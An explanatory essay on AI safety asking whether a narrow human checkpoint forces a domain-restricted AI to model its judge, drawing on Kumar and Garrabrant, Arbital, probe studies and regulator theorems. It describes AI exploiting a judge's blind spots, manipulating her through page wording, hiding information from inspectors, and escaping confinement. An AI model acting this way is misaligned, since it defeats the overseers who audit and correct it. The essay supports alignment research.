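# Does a thin human interface force an AI system to model its human judge?

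## What is a thin human interface, and why would anyone rely on one?

A thin human interface is a checkpoint where a person receives only a little material from an AI system and gives only a few short answers, on which the system's further work depends. Thin interfaces appear in proposals to make very capable AI safer by limiting what it knows about. The builders train and use a *domain-restricted* system only on a technical subject, such as physics, mathematics or materials design, and keep information about people out of it as far as they can. Such a system may outdo every expert in its subject and still contain no information about what anyone wants from it, so a person has to supply that information through the thin interface.

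The builders try to leave out a *human model*, which is any information inside a system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. The definition covers both a detailed simulation of one woman's reasoning and a table of how often she answers yes. Much of the dispute is about how detailed a useful system's human model has to be.

Suppose a company that makes turbine blades wants a metal that is lighter than its current one and no weaker in the heat, and it has a system that searches for new alloys. The *solver*, the part that does the technical work, runs through millions of compositions and heat treatments and simulates how each resulting alloy stretches, cracks, corrodes and melts. An engineer, the *judge*, reviews the work at a checkpoint. The system is allowed to show her one page and ask her ten yes/no questions. Her answers, called *verdicts*, accept, reject or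 steer the work. The *presenter*, which may be a clever program or a fixed form, fills the page and words the questions.

Ten yes/no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so the engineer can steer the search down one of at most 1,024 paths. There are millions of candidates, so a great deal depends on which ten questions she gets. The lightest alloy might contain a metal that the company has trouble buying, the simulation might be extrapolating above a certain temperature, or the runner-up might be a little heavier but far easier to weld. Three facts like these fit on a page, but a search of this size turns up thousands, so most have to be left out.

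Ordinary software already has exchanges like this. Release notes by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) for an agent that writes database queries describe tools that stop mid-job, ask the user a yes/no or multiple-choice question, and wait for her answer. That agent shows the user a query in full before she approves saving it, which is possible because a query is short. The safety proposals combine the narrow checkpoint with a solver that knows as little as possible about the person behind it, whereas nobody tries to keep knowledge of people out of agents like this one.

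### The case for leaving people out

The main arguments come from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked for more work on safe systems that don't use human models. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures used to find out, such as asking a person whether a design looks good to her in the time she has. In their usage, human models capture these procedures. If a system optimizes hard for the result of such a procedure, that result can stop reflecting what people want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring well once somebody aims at it.

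Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of developers using an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first run it on data from an imaginary city, then on stranger imaginary cities, and get reasonable-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the developers should go ahead with the real city depends heavily on whether they built the AI with human modelling. If the AI has learned about transit but little about its examiners, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it has also learned what examiners approve of, the design might look good for that reason instead, and the examiners can't rule this out by looking harder, because the AI has a model of how they judge. The developers want an independent audit, and human modelling makes it less independent by raising the mutual information between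 the AI's outputs and the human judgement that checks them (mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another). Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose score becomes a worse measure of what she knows about the subject as it improves.

This is a qualitative argument, but some invented numbers show how much may hang on it. Let 10% of the alloys that the solver puts forward be good, and let the engineer pass 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. Out of 1,000 candidates she passes 95 good and 45 bad, and the probability that a passed candidate is good is

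P(good | passed) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68.

Now let the solver know her blind spots. She never asks about corrosion in salt air, say, and the solver's bad candidates are mostly of the sort that fail in salt air, so that 80% of them pass. The same formula gives

P(good | passed) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 0.12.

Without any check, the probability that an alloy was good was 0.10. The engineer is as competent as before and still passes 95% of the good alloys, but her approval now multiplies the odds that an alloy is good by about 1.2, down from 19. To bring the probability for an approved alloy back to 0.68 with such a solver, 64% of its candidates would have to be good before she looked at any. A defender of human models could reply that a solver that understands what engineers need could well propose more good alloys to begin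 with.

Knowing the engineer's blind spots raises the pass rate of bad candidates from 5% to 80% only if something in the system also selects candidates for their chance of passing. A solver that knows nothing about the engineer can still hit her blind spots if it shares them, for instance because its simulator and her training both rely on the same mistaken corrosion tables. Keeping the solver ignorant of her therefore protects the audit only against errors aimed at her blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that a weaker pressure towards fooling the auditors remains whenever designers debug and retry until something passes.

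Kumar and Garrabrant worry that knowledge of people could do harm even in a system that has no reason to aim at the judge. A first advanced system may differ from its design because of implementation bugs, and they would prefer the resulting misbehaviour to have nothing to do with human preferences. In their toy example, a system ends up pursuing the reverse of its objective without limit, which is bad if the objective concerns puzzles but much worse if it faithfully encodes what people care about. An outside party could also extort a system that values what people care about by threatening those things. A system that has gone wrong in some other way can more easily hide its activity or break out of its confinement if it has a good psychological model of the people watching. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They add that detailed models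 of people might themselves be beings that can suffer, and that predicting goal-directed humans might produce goal-directed subsystems, though they consider this last increase in risk small.

By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason had changed. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation in which Garrabrant told Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, that he now cared most about what overseers can see when they inspect a system's internals. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to tell a machine's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about humans. He saw no hope of their telling a machine that models humans for a legitimate purpose from one that models them in order to manipulate. On this view, the safe rule is that the system should not model people at all, because that is the only rule overseers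 have a chance of enforcing. This position is more demanding than the 2019 one. A little knowledge of the judge weakens an audit only slightly, but if the presenter needs even a modest model of the engineer, overseers can no longer treat reasoning about her inside the machine as a warning sign.

### What its advocates concede

Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that anyone knew how to do this. The first of several difficulties they name is making such a system useful. Human preferences are the most direct source of information about what is worth doing, and a system cut off from them may be very good at proving theorems or arranging atoms without anyone being able to use those abilities to make the future better. They say that either humans alone or another system without human models must convert useful tasks into well-specified tasks that don't refer to people.

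Another problem is leakage, where a specification reveals something about people through its content or the way it was written. A transit system is for passengers, so its specification almost has to describe them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. In the alloy search, a requirement that the metal be weldable by hand contains some information about welders. Written specifications are also fragile, because people forget to include things they care about. The usual remedy is to let the machine work out what the user meant, and the authors found it hard to see how a machine could do so without modelling the user. Finally, a system with human models may perform better at many of the tasks people want done.

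The first and third difficulties are why we have a checkpoint. If the specification is incomplete and the solver cannot guess the rest, a person has to fill the gaps as they appear, and she can only fill the ones she notices.

### Two designs of this family

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a *behaviorist genie*. In this literature, a genie is an AI that carries out limited orders one after another rather than pursuing long-term aims of its own. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment, defines this kind as an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. It would understand matter and technology extremely well but barely understand minds. One way to build it is to have the system itself recognise when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about a mind, and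 hand that problem to the approved class. The other is to use a system that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its makers know, and has been shaped by them to have little capacity for modelling people.

The entry also suggests that designers might allow the AI a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, provided that the model is not good enough to manipulate them psychologically. The AI would then still do a small amount of psychological modeling of the people it deals with. Arbital gives no test for whether a model is safe by this standard. An unsigned commenter beneath the entry doubts the whole approach, arguing that if a design is under control only until the AI starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble anyway.

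Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the wider class of designs to which the genie belongs, in which people keep a large share of the work. The users choose the goals and judge which short-term goals serve their long-term ends. The AI asks them about ambiguities it manages to identify, describes its plans and the probable consequences for them to check, and then acts. The users look at the results and make further requests. The page's open problems include how to prioritise what to ask the user, how to avoid manipulating her in the asking, and how to explain things to programmers without "putting the programmers inside an argmax", the operation of picking whichever option scores highest. An AI that picks the explanation with the best measured effect on its listeners is searching over ways to affect them, and nothing in the search distinguishes informing them from persuading them.

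The second design is *STEM AI*, which Hubinger (2020) analysed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The builders train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to make sure that it considers nothing outside those subjects. The motive, for which Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models*, is that a model without a complex picture of human behaviour is far less able to trick anyone. He doubts that this restriction is enough, since a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still create other models that think about forbidden ones.

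STEM AI leaves people even more to do than the genie does. They pick the problems and decide what to do with the resulting protein structures or nanotechnology. They also have to align every later, more general AI without its help, because aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about humans, and STEM AI's guarantee of safety comes from not doing so. Hubinger worries that the technology might make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. His description does not include a checkpoint. But an alloy is useful only if it leaves the sandbox, and as soon as an engineer has to choose between candidates, there is an interface, and some person or system has decided what it shows.

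### The objection

The thin interface looks like a way of having human judgement without a machine that studies humans. The objection to it runs as follows.

1. The solver's work is too large for the judge to read, so something must select what she sees and is asked.
2. Good selection depends on what she knows and values.
3. Whatever selects well must therefore represent what she knows and values.
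4. So the system contains a human model after all.

An advocate of domain restriction can resist the first premise by pointing to results that no one needs to read. In a transcript published by Bensinger, Garrabrant wondered whether superhuman scientific work was possible without human modelling. Shah replied that it almost certainly was, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists can compare a predicted shape with a measured one and ignore the computation behind it. Similarly, the engineer can have a bar of the new alloy cast and pull it until it breaks. An objector will ask who chose the pulling test over the salt-air test, and add that no test settles how much brittleness is worth a given saving in weight.

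Ordinary experience supports the second premise. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists, among the open challenges for present-day AI agents, choosing an appropriate level of detail and helping a person verify what an agent does. It is hard to say what level of detail is appropriate without saying for whom. Yet the comments beneath Arbital's page on task-directed AI contain a direct attack on the premise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that he did not think an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user well, since "do no harm" seems to require predicting what she would describe as a harm. The genie's defender answered that an AI could try to affect as little as possible and report whatever large effects it still expected. This rule for filling the page depends on the size of effects in the world,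 not on the reader. It would waste some of her attention on large effects that she does not mind, and it might omit a small one that she would mind very much. Christiano remained sceptical that the problem was any easier in this form.

Someone who accepts the first two premises may still doubt the third. Suppose an experienced metallurgist designed a form years ago, with spaces for density, melting point, corrosion and cost, and the presenter merely fills it in. The page may suit the engineer very well without the form making any predictions about her, because the metallurgist already knew what engineers need. The advocate would consider this ideal, since people are doing the modelling of people. The objector can reply that the form is a fixed record of the metallurgist's knowledge, or that it will work only as long as the solver's discoveries fit its spaces, and a useful solver will eventually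 discover something that doesn't fit.

The last step depends on what counts as the "system". If the presenter holds a model of the engineer and the solver has no access to it, the whole machine contains a human model but the part that invents alloys does not, and keeping the model out of that part may be all that Kumar and Garrabrant's audit requires. One could also accept the conclusion and deny that it matters. Shah wanted to rate how much systems model humans on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of sorting them into those that do and those that do not, and he held that a system's position depends mainly on the task. He said that an AI always needs some information about human preferences to do anything that people like. For him, a presenter that knows a little about one engineer would score low on the scale. Garrabrant had said earlier in the same conversation that what mattered to him was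 whether there was "modeling of humans at all".

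## What counts as a model of the judge?

According to the objection, the system contains a human model after all. Even a table of how often the engineer says yes would count as one. Two people could agree on every detail of how the alloy system works and still disagree about whether it models its judge, so it is more useful to ask how much of the engineer it models. The levels below range from almost no model to a model of how to change her mind.

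| Level | What the system would hold about the engineer | Danger that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| 0, channel facts | She sees one page and gives ten yes/no answers. | None |
| 1, answer frequencies | She says yes to 60% of questions about welding and 30% of questions about cost. | The solver can favour the kinds of alloy she usually passes. |
| 2, error profile | She passes 80% of the bad alloys that fail in salt air. | Her approval stops being good evidence. |
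| 3, knowledge model | She understands metal fatigue but wrongly believes that hafnium is easy to buy. | The presenter can hide a fault behind a false belief or a term she can't follow. |
| 4, value model | She would accept 2% more weight for an easier weld, even in a kind of alloy she has never seen. | A bug can turn the system against what she cares about, and outsiders can extort it. |
| 5, influence model | She says yes more often if the page gives the cost before the corrosion results. | The presenter can manipulate her. |

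Level 0 isn't a model of the human, because it predicts only that the engineer will answer yes or no, which the interface forces her to do. Even models low on the scale can cause trouble for the audit. In the salt-air example, the solver had information about one blind spot and none about what the engineer wanted or how to persuade her, but that was enough to cut the probability that an approved alloy was good from 0.68 to 0.12. Information about how often she gives each answer does less damage, because it mixes her mistakes with her correct verdicts. If she approves more nickel alloys than titanium ones, the nickel alloys may simply be better.

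Kumar and Garrabrant write that a misbehaving system could use a psychological model to infer what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook, and how they might respond to different behaviour. An error profile covers the mistakes and loopholes, but predicting responses takes an influence model. Their worries about simulations that suffer and goal-directed subsystems depend on how the system arrives at its predictions, so they don't fit on the scale. A lookup table would raise neither worry at any level, while a detailed simulation of the engineer might raise both, even if the builders ran it only to find out how often she says yes.

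A higher-level model doesn't have to be bigger. Suppose the presenter sometimes writes "3% of blades crack" and sometimes "97% of blades do not crack", and finds that the engineer accepts the first wording 40% of the time and the second 70%. These two numbers are an influence model, and a system could have them without representing anything she believes or wants. It is also hard to stop at a lower level once predictions are good, because a presenter that can predict her verdict on any page can also predict how to change it. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, yes or no. Anyone with such a model of the engineer can give it two descriptions of the same alloy and see which one she would be more likely to approve.

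### Who holds the model

The scale doesn't distinguish a model held by the system from one held by its designer. Suppose the metallurgist who designed the form put corrosion at the top because he had watched engineers forget about it. The order of the rows then reflects his error profile of the engineers, but the presenter that fills in the form has only the channel facts. It can't work out what an engineer would overlook if the corrosion row were missing, and it will keep printing corrosion first long after engineers have stopped forgetting it.

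This arrangement is less secure if the solver can read the form. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considered a system that is trained to answer questions but might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. He asked whether its builders could prevent this by hiding information about people from it. He thought that some would inevitably leak, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The metallurgist's form is one example, since a capable solver might infer from it that engineers worry about corrosion and that nobody checks for anything that has no row. Christiano allowed that moderate leakage might be fine, but he compared the approach to "security through obscurity" because it relies on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated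 system. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans.

### Measuring information about the judge

To find out whether a system models its judge, an inspector could look inside the system for information about the judge, try to reconstruct a model of the judge from the system's behaviour, or swap the judge for someone else and see whether the output changes.

The standard measure of information is mutual information, the same quantity that makes an audit less independent when it is high. For variables X and Y it is

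I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the result is in bits. Let X be whether an engineer worries about corrosion, which half of them do, and let Y be whether a certain unit inside the presenter is on. Suppose the unit is on for 90% of the worriers and off for 90% of the others. Then each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45, each mismatched pair has probability 0.05, and

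I(X;Y) = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A perfect match would give 1 bit, and a unit that matched only half the time would give 0.

A system can share information with the judge without modelling her. Suppose half of all alloys are good, and the solver's rating and the engineer's verdict are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of alloys, which comes to about 0.32 bits of mutual information, even though the solver has never received any information about the engineer. They agree because both judgments depend on the alloy's quality. If the inspector measures mutual information conditional on that quality, she gets 0. Donald Hobson, an audience member at the 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah, suggested a similar correction, which was to condition on physics and other background facts. Garrabrant answered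 that he had not meant mutual information as the actual criterion. He thought the right concept had yet to be invented, and provisionally called it "logical mutual information".

The measure can also miss a model that is there. *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, a forum post, describes an AI that may act only in ways that carry no mutual information about some secret. If the secret is a password, the AI can't use it, and if it is an understanding of human psychology, the AI can't brainwash anyone. The post's author then found a flaw in the scheme. The AI can flip a coin in public and write down only whether the secret bit matches the coin. The note alone carries no information about the secret, but anyone who saw the coin can use the note to work out the secret bit. In the same way, a presenter could spread a fact about the engineer over two units, neither of which carries any information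 about it alone. The inspector would have to examine units in combination, and a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

Enforcing zero information also has a drawback. In the post's example, a burglar tries the combinations of a door lock from 0 to 500 and gives up if none works. An AI that must keep the combination secret can't acknowledge the burglar, because his presence is evidence about the number. Similarly, in the alloy search, the company's current blade reflects what its engineers like, so a solver that must reveal nothing about them might have to ignore the metal it is supposed to improve on.

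Measuring information about people in general is harder still, because mutual information is defined only for things that can vary. An inspector can try the presenter on a hundred engineers and see whether its internals vary with them. But if every engineer forgets about salt air, the measured information about this weakness is 0, however precisely the system represents it. To measure what a system has learned about humans in general, she would have to repeat the whole training process in worlds with different humans. A comment beneath Christiano's post raises this difficulty and considers a substitute, in which the builders train the system until an adversary, a second program, can't extract facts about humans from the system's intermediate states. This works only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. If the builders train it to answer questions about humans, it may learn the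 answers for itself, and then its success isn't evidence of what the system has learned. If they give it too little time or computing power to do so, the system might disguise what it has learned well enough to get past it.

In practice, researchers use *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from inside the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes they used for reading were right 94–98% of the time, which they took as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, and it scored 92–98%. Every reading probe's accuracy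 fell within the margin of error of this baseline. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written the conversations while playing users of a given age or education, so the text contained clues by design. Garg concludes that the probes can't establish that the chatbot models its user, though he stresses that they don't rule it out.

Garg's baseline would be useful in itself for a domain-restricted system. The solver's inputs ought to contain almost no clues about the engineer, so a simple classifier should do little better than chance on them. If it did much better, the builders would have found a leak before anyone looked inside the solver. If a probe beat the classifier by a wide margin, that would be good evidence that the solver was inferring more about the engineer than is apparent from its inputs. As Garg notes, though, a network need not use the information that a probe can find in it.

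### Reconstructing the model and swapping the judge

Behaviour shows what a system uses. Suppose the presenter asks about welding only when two alloys differ by less than 2% in weight. An outsider could infer that the question would be pointless with a larger difference, perhaps because the engineer always chooses a much lighter alloy. From enough such choices, the outsider could infer what she wants, and there are theorems on when sufficiently good behaviour makes this possible. However, the metallurgist could have written the 2% rule into his form, in which case the outsider has reconstructed the metallurgist's model. Testing the system in a situation the metallurgist didn't foresee can help show whether it has its own model. If the engineers start joining blades with a new glue, a presenter that can reason about them might drop the welding question, whereas the form will still include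 it.

Researchers can ask a chatbot directly about its user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models conversations, each followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their gender or education. They averaged each answer's probability over shuffled orderings of the options. The resulting probabilities describe the model's view of the user, which may be wrong.

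They then changed who the model took its user to be by editing its internal state. They trained one mathematical map to compress the model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers, and another to write these numbers into a second copy that had not been given the conversation, so that the copy would answer questions about the user in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 128 numbers flipped 78% of answers about the targeted trait, while an equally strong change in a random direction flipped 13%. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low made the travel recommendations cheaper. Changing the user's inferred intent also changed whether models refused an identically worded harmful request. The edits were far from precise, and also flipped 37% of answers about traits they weren't meant to change.

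Altering the representation alters what these models do, which is much better evidence that they represent their users than a probe score is. The models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they learned from a great deal of human text, so the result is weak evidence about a system trained only on metals. But the inspector could run the same experiment on the alloy presenter by replacing the engineer with a corrosion specialist, keeping the alloys the same, and comparing the pages.

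A system that shows every reader the same page may still model its judge, because it might have learned one detailed picture of engineers in general and be applying it to everybody. Changing the page for different readers doesn't prove that the system models them, either. If the metallurgist's form has a box marked "corrosion specialist" that adds an appendix, the system uses one fact about its reader, but the metallurgist worked out what specialists need.

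### Is a small model of the judge safe?

Shah said that a system's place on his scale from 0 to 10 depends mainly on its task, rather than on the source of its training feedback. His example in the conversation that Bensinger published was iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme in which people break hard problems into easier ones and a model learns to reproduce the results. He thought one could use it to build a very capable physics system that knows little about people. A system for sales or marketing would end up high on the scale however its builders trained it. When Garrabrant pressed him, he conceded that people who give feedback on a system's reasoning as well as its results also give it more information about themselves. Applied to the alloy machine, his claim puts the solver low on the scale and the presenter higher, since the presenter's task is to inform a person.

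Garrabrant cared more about where overseers can draw a line than about the amount. A ban on all modelling of people is easier to enforce because thoughts about physics and thoughts about people at least have different subjects, whereas honest modelling and manipulation may involve the same facts about the same person. For example, the presenter might work out that the engineer will forget about salt air, either to put salt air at the top of the page or to leave it off. An overseer who looks in before the last step will see the same computation in both cases. I find this the more persuasive argument when the model of the judge is buried in a large network. It is weaker when the model is a short table of answer frequencies, which an overseer can read line by line.

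Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's legitimate work gets closer to manipulation, but he expected oversight to be good enough. Overseers could search the network for concepts related to deception, train it on cases designed to make it misbehave, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. He also doubted that a sharp distinction separates good reasoning from what humans want, which would make Garrabrant's line harder to draw than it sounds. He thought a system's ignorance of people would protect them only up to a point. A system far more capable than any human, if it had goals of its own, might want more resources, learn about the people in its way, and quickly act against them. Builders who used human feedback could at least hope that the system would try to help.

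Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. He granted that a system that learns to reason without human guidance might do so in alien ways that are hard to follow. He didn't claim to know which approach was riskier, and he wanted people to study both because the risks are so different. Shah thought that the approach without human models was unlikely to succeed and would not have put resources into it.

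Another question from the audience was whether a ban should cover decision theory, the study of how any agent should choose. A system that had never seen a fact about humans might still reason that some agent was running it, and try to attack that agent. Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was "already scary, but not as scary", and Shah agreed that a ban should probably include it. The alloy solver could know only the channel facts about the engineer and still have a theory that applies to her, because she has goals and makes choices. Garrabrant worried that it might be impossible to do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. If so, a ban on such thinking would rule out the systems it was meant to make safe.

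## Do mathematical theorems show that a good interface must contain such a model?

The objection's third premise is that whatever selects well for the engineer must represent what she knows and values. A famous theorem seems to prove something more general. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied *regulators*, devices that keep another system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. Designers had treated modeling the system as one option among several, but Conant and Ashby concluded that it is necessary, because any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They added that a living brain, insofar as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. On this reading, a presenter that reliably gets sound verdicts from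 the engineer must be a model of her.

Researchers still cite the theorem for this strong claim, which its proof doesn't establish. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) takes the theorem to mean that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Suppose the presenter can see whether the engineer is busy or free, and prints either a short page or a long one. Conant and Ashby's regulator succeeds by making the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator responds the same way whenever it meets the same state. Conant and Ashby call the rule that links states to responses a model.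 In this sense, "short page if busy, long page if free" would be a model of the engineer. If short pages always work, "short page, whoever is reading" would also be a model, because a rule that ignores the state is still a rule. The metallurgist's form also ignores the engineer's state, so the theorem doesn't distinguish it from a presenter that simulates her mind.

Wentworth (2021) describes the same gap in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof shows at most that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then responds to it. A printed multiplication table is equivalent to a calculator in the same way, since it gives the same answers without doing any arithmetic. Wentworth calls the stronger claim, that the regulator reconstructs the system internally, false. He also offers a modified theorem, with a condition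 under which an optimal regulator with nothing superfluous must build an internal model.

Control engineers have a more exact result called the internal model principle. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) complains that Conant and Ashby defined both "model" and "good" too loosely, and regards this principle as the rigorous statement of their idea. It says that to cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a steady hum needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle holds for linear systems, whose response to two inputs together is the sum of their responses to each. Engineers have extended it to some other systems under extra conditions, but no equally general version exists. Nobody has shown that a person reading a page about alloys meets any of these conditions.

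### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every successful regulator, but they change what "model" means. They treat the regulator and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings step by step. An observer decides which combined states of the two machines count as success. The regulator is good if there is some non-empty collection R of successful combined states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For each state x of the regulator, the observer can then write down

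ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R},

which is the set of environment states y that R allows alongside x. She can interpret this set as what the regulator believes about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. After each action and reading, the new set includes every state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible, though it may also include others, as if the reasoner had forgotten something.

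For example, suppose the engineer ticks a box only when she will have time for a long page tomorrow, and sometimes forgets to tick it. The presenter prints a long page after a tick and a short page otherwise, and success means never giving a long page to a busy engineer. R then consists of (long, free), (short, free) and (short, busy), so ψ(long) = {free} and ψ(short) = {free, busy}. An observer can interpret the presenter as believing that the engineer is free when it prints a long page, and as having no opinion when it prints a short one. These beliefs are true and respond to evidence, even though the entire mechanism is a switch connected to a tick box.

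The observer could not have found these beliefs by examining the presenter alone. R consists of pairs of presenter states and engineer states, so the observer had to know how the engineer behaves before writing R down. The observer also chose what counts as success, and with a different choice she would have attributed different beliefs to the same switch. This is why "can be interpreted as having a model" is a weaker claim than "contains a model". If a system contains a model of the engineer, someone who knows nothing about the engineer should be able to learn about her from the system.

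Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Their theorem assigns it a single belief that never changes, however complicated the world around it is. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. By the theorem, both have models, but the doorstop's is trivial and gives it no information it could use against anyone. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The metallurgist's form is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective, because nothing in it changes with the engineer.

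Ruffini avoids dependence on an observer by measuring shared information directly. He treats the regulator and the world as computer programs, and says that the regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest full description of the world. A regulator does well if switching it on makes the world's output more compressible. Given a prior that favours short programs, if the regulator makes the output Δ bits more compressible, a pair of programs becomes less probable by a factor of roughly 2 for every bit that their shared information falls short of Δ, so a pair ten bits short is about a thousand times less probable.

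This measure applies to individual objects, so it could detect knowledge of a weakness that all engineers share, which ordinary mutual information would miss. However, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object. The measure also credits the metallurgist's form with everything he put into it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only an agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. If so, the agent must contain that information. Their proof supports the test of reconstructing a model from behaviour. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that researchers use "world model" loosely, but Richens and colleagues define it narrowly. They mean an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of the probability P that the environment moves from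 one given state to another after a given action.

In their setting, the environment has finitely many states and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent is given a goal, the simplest kind being to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained, such as reaching one state and then another, or combined as alternatives. A goal's *depth* n is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. If it is unlikely to succeed in finding her, a competent robot will attempt the repair, so its choice gives some information about a person.

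The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it, except that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. Their Theorem 1 then guarantees that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

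|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.37 at n = 5, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. At n = 51, the bound is 0.11. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as n grows. An agent with some success at very long tasks must therefore hold accurate information about its environment, even if it falls well short of the best agent. It can still be ignorant of rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.02, which allows an estimate of zero.

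The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the engineer takes the place of the environment and says yes to 70% of pages that give the cost first. An inspector who doesn't know this figure asks the presenter either to start with a blue sheet and then get at most k yeses from ten such pages, or to start with a white sheet and then get more than k. The colour doesn't affect the engineer and only shows the inspector which option the presenter has picked.

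The chance of at most six yeses is 0.35, so at k = 6 a perfect presenter starts with white. The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so at k = 7 it starts with blue. The inspector sees the switch at seven and estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more pages would narrow the range. An imperfect presenter may pick the less likely alternative as long as its chance is at least (1 − δ) times the other's. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at six, seven or eight. Each page adds two steps to the chain, one to return the engineer to the same condition and one for her answer. The opening choice adds one more, so the depth is twice the number of pages plus one.

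Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 200, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents were designed to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows only that an inspector can extract a model from the choices of an agent that has one. The claim that an agent built without a model must acquire one rests on the theorem.

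If the engineer is the environment and the pages are the actions, the recovered probabilities are predictions of how each page would change her state or her answers. That is an influence model, level 5 on the scale. Where Theorem 1 applies to a presenter, the presenter's policy must encode the kind of model that makes manipulation possible, not just a table of answer frequencies. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also see a benefit for safety, since overseers could extract what a capable agent knows without access to its internals.

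### One message or many rounds

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues examined agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. According to their Theorem 2, even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can use its choices to narrow any of the probabilities to less than the full range from 0 to 1.

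To be optimal at immediate goals, an agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every action is then equally good, so any choices are optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The agent's choices can't rule out any of these environments, so they can't rule out any value of P.

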